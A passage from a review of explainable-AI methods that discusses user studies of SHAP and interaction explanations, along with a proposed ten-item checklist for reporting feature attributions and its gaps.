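Later work on SHAP is less encouraging. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed explanations against European data protection law. Some found the SHAP plot "somewhat useful", one found it "too difficult for me" and two thought it could mislead. Some also thought it would only partly help a customer contest a decision.

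In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether Shapley values help people judge risky cases. They compared eight versions that differ in how they treat absent inputs, including fixed baselines, the marginal rule and the conditional rule. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews on four public datasets and one set of real financial transactions. In each review, they judged whether the case was risky and rated their confidence. The screen showed the model's score with a bar chart of Shapley values and short written reasons, in the same layout for every version. Each participant also reviewed cases without an explanation, for comparison.

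No version made the decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made people more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead analysts to trust the model too much. Two common quality measures, the concentration of the scores on a few inputs and their faithfulness to the model, did not reliably predict how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt. This is direct evidence against treating a small number of components as a substitute for testing explanations on people. However, the study measured decisions about risk, not understanding of the model. An explanation could describe the model correctly and still not help an analyst who already sees the model's score.

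There is little evidence on how well people understand interactions. In the study of *FINCH* (2025), a tool that shows how several inputs jointly affect a prediction, all participants had a lot of experience in machine learning. They quickly understood how the tool selects similar cases but had the most trouble with its display of interaction effects.

The CALM study suggests that expertise doesn't solve this. Among the 13 participants who rated themselves advanced or expert, 65% of answers were correct with CALM's curves and 31% with a main effect and heat maps. Across all 25 participants, the gap was widest when they were asked how long the hour takes to lower the prediction, where 40% of answers were correct with the curves and 12% with the heat maps. The model with heat maps has no terms with more than two inputs, and its terms add up exactly, but meeting those two criteria didn't make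 it readable enough. Practice may explain part of the difference.

Both studies tested ways of displaying interactions, but neither compared an explanation that includes interactions with the same explanation without them. They therefore don't show whether a list of pairwise scores helps people more than single scores do. On explanations in general, the 2025 review cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent effects on trust, understanding and performance.

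### Start with the question

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should define the task precisely and then find a method that addresses it directly. In the running example, someone may ask whether the flag would disappear if the patient no longer had symptom 1. The model outputs 0 at (0,1), so it would, and no decomposition is needed. Someone who asks why this patient's output is above average needs a comparison with the population, and therefore a removal rule. Someone who asks which symptom matters most across all patients needs shares of variance.

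Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make a related argument: since no attribution method is free of assumptions, authors should report the ones they made. Their survey, from July 2026, proposes a checklist of ten items and illustrates it with a credit-risk model:

| What to report | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|
| Model and the output to explain | Boosted trees, probability of default |
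| What counts as an input, and how the scores are displayed | 14 columns of a table |
| Baseline or reference distribution | 1,000 samples from the training data |
| Removal rule | Marginal |
| Path, or choice of groups to evaluate | Exact TreeSHAP calculation |
| Axioms the method satisfies and fails | Efficiency, symmetry, additivity and others satisfied |
| Approximation error and randomness | No sampling error |
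| Whether the scores change when the model's weights or the training labels are randomized | Passed |
| A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Mean squared error of 0.012 in predicting the effect of small random changes |
| Known problems that apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It would prevent many of the misunderstandings described in earlier sections, because analysts who report different removal rules have no reason to expect the same scores. For explanations with interactions, authors would also need to state the order limit and how they handled larger ones.

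The two impossibility theorems reveal gaps in the checklist. No item requires checking whether retraining changes the scores, although the credit example contains the kind of correlated pair that Caraker and colleagues warn about. The first three items appear under the heading of specifying the question, but they cover the model, the inputs and the baseline and omit what the reader wants to find out. The checklist also doesn't require a test with people. An author could complete all ten items and still publish scores that an applicant can't use to decide whether to raise or lower an input.
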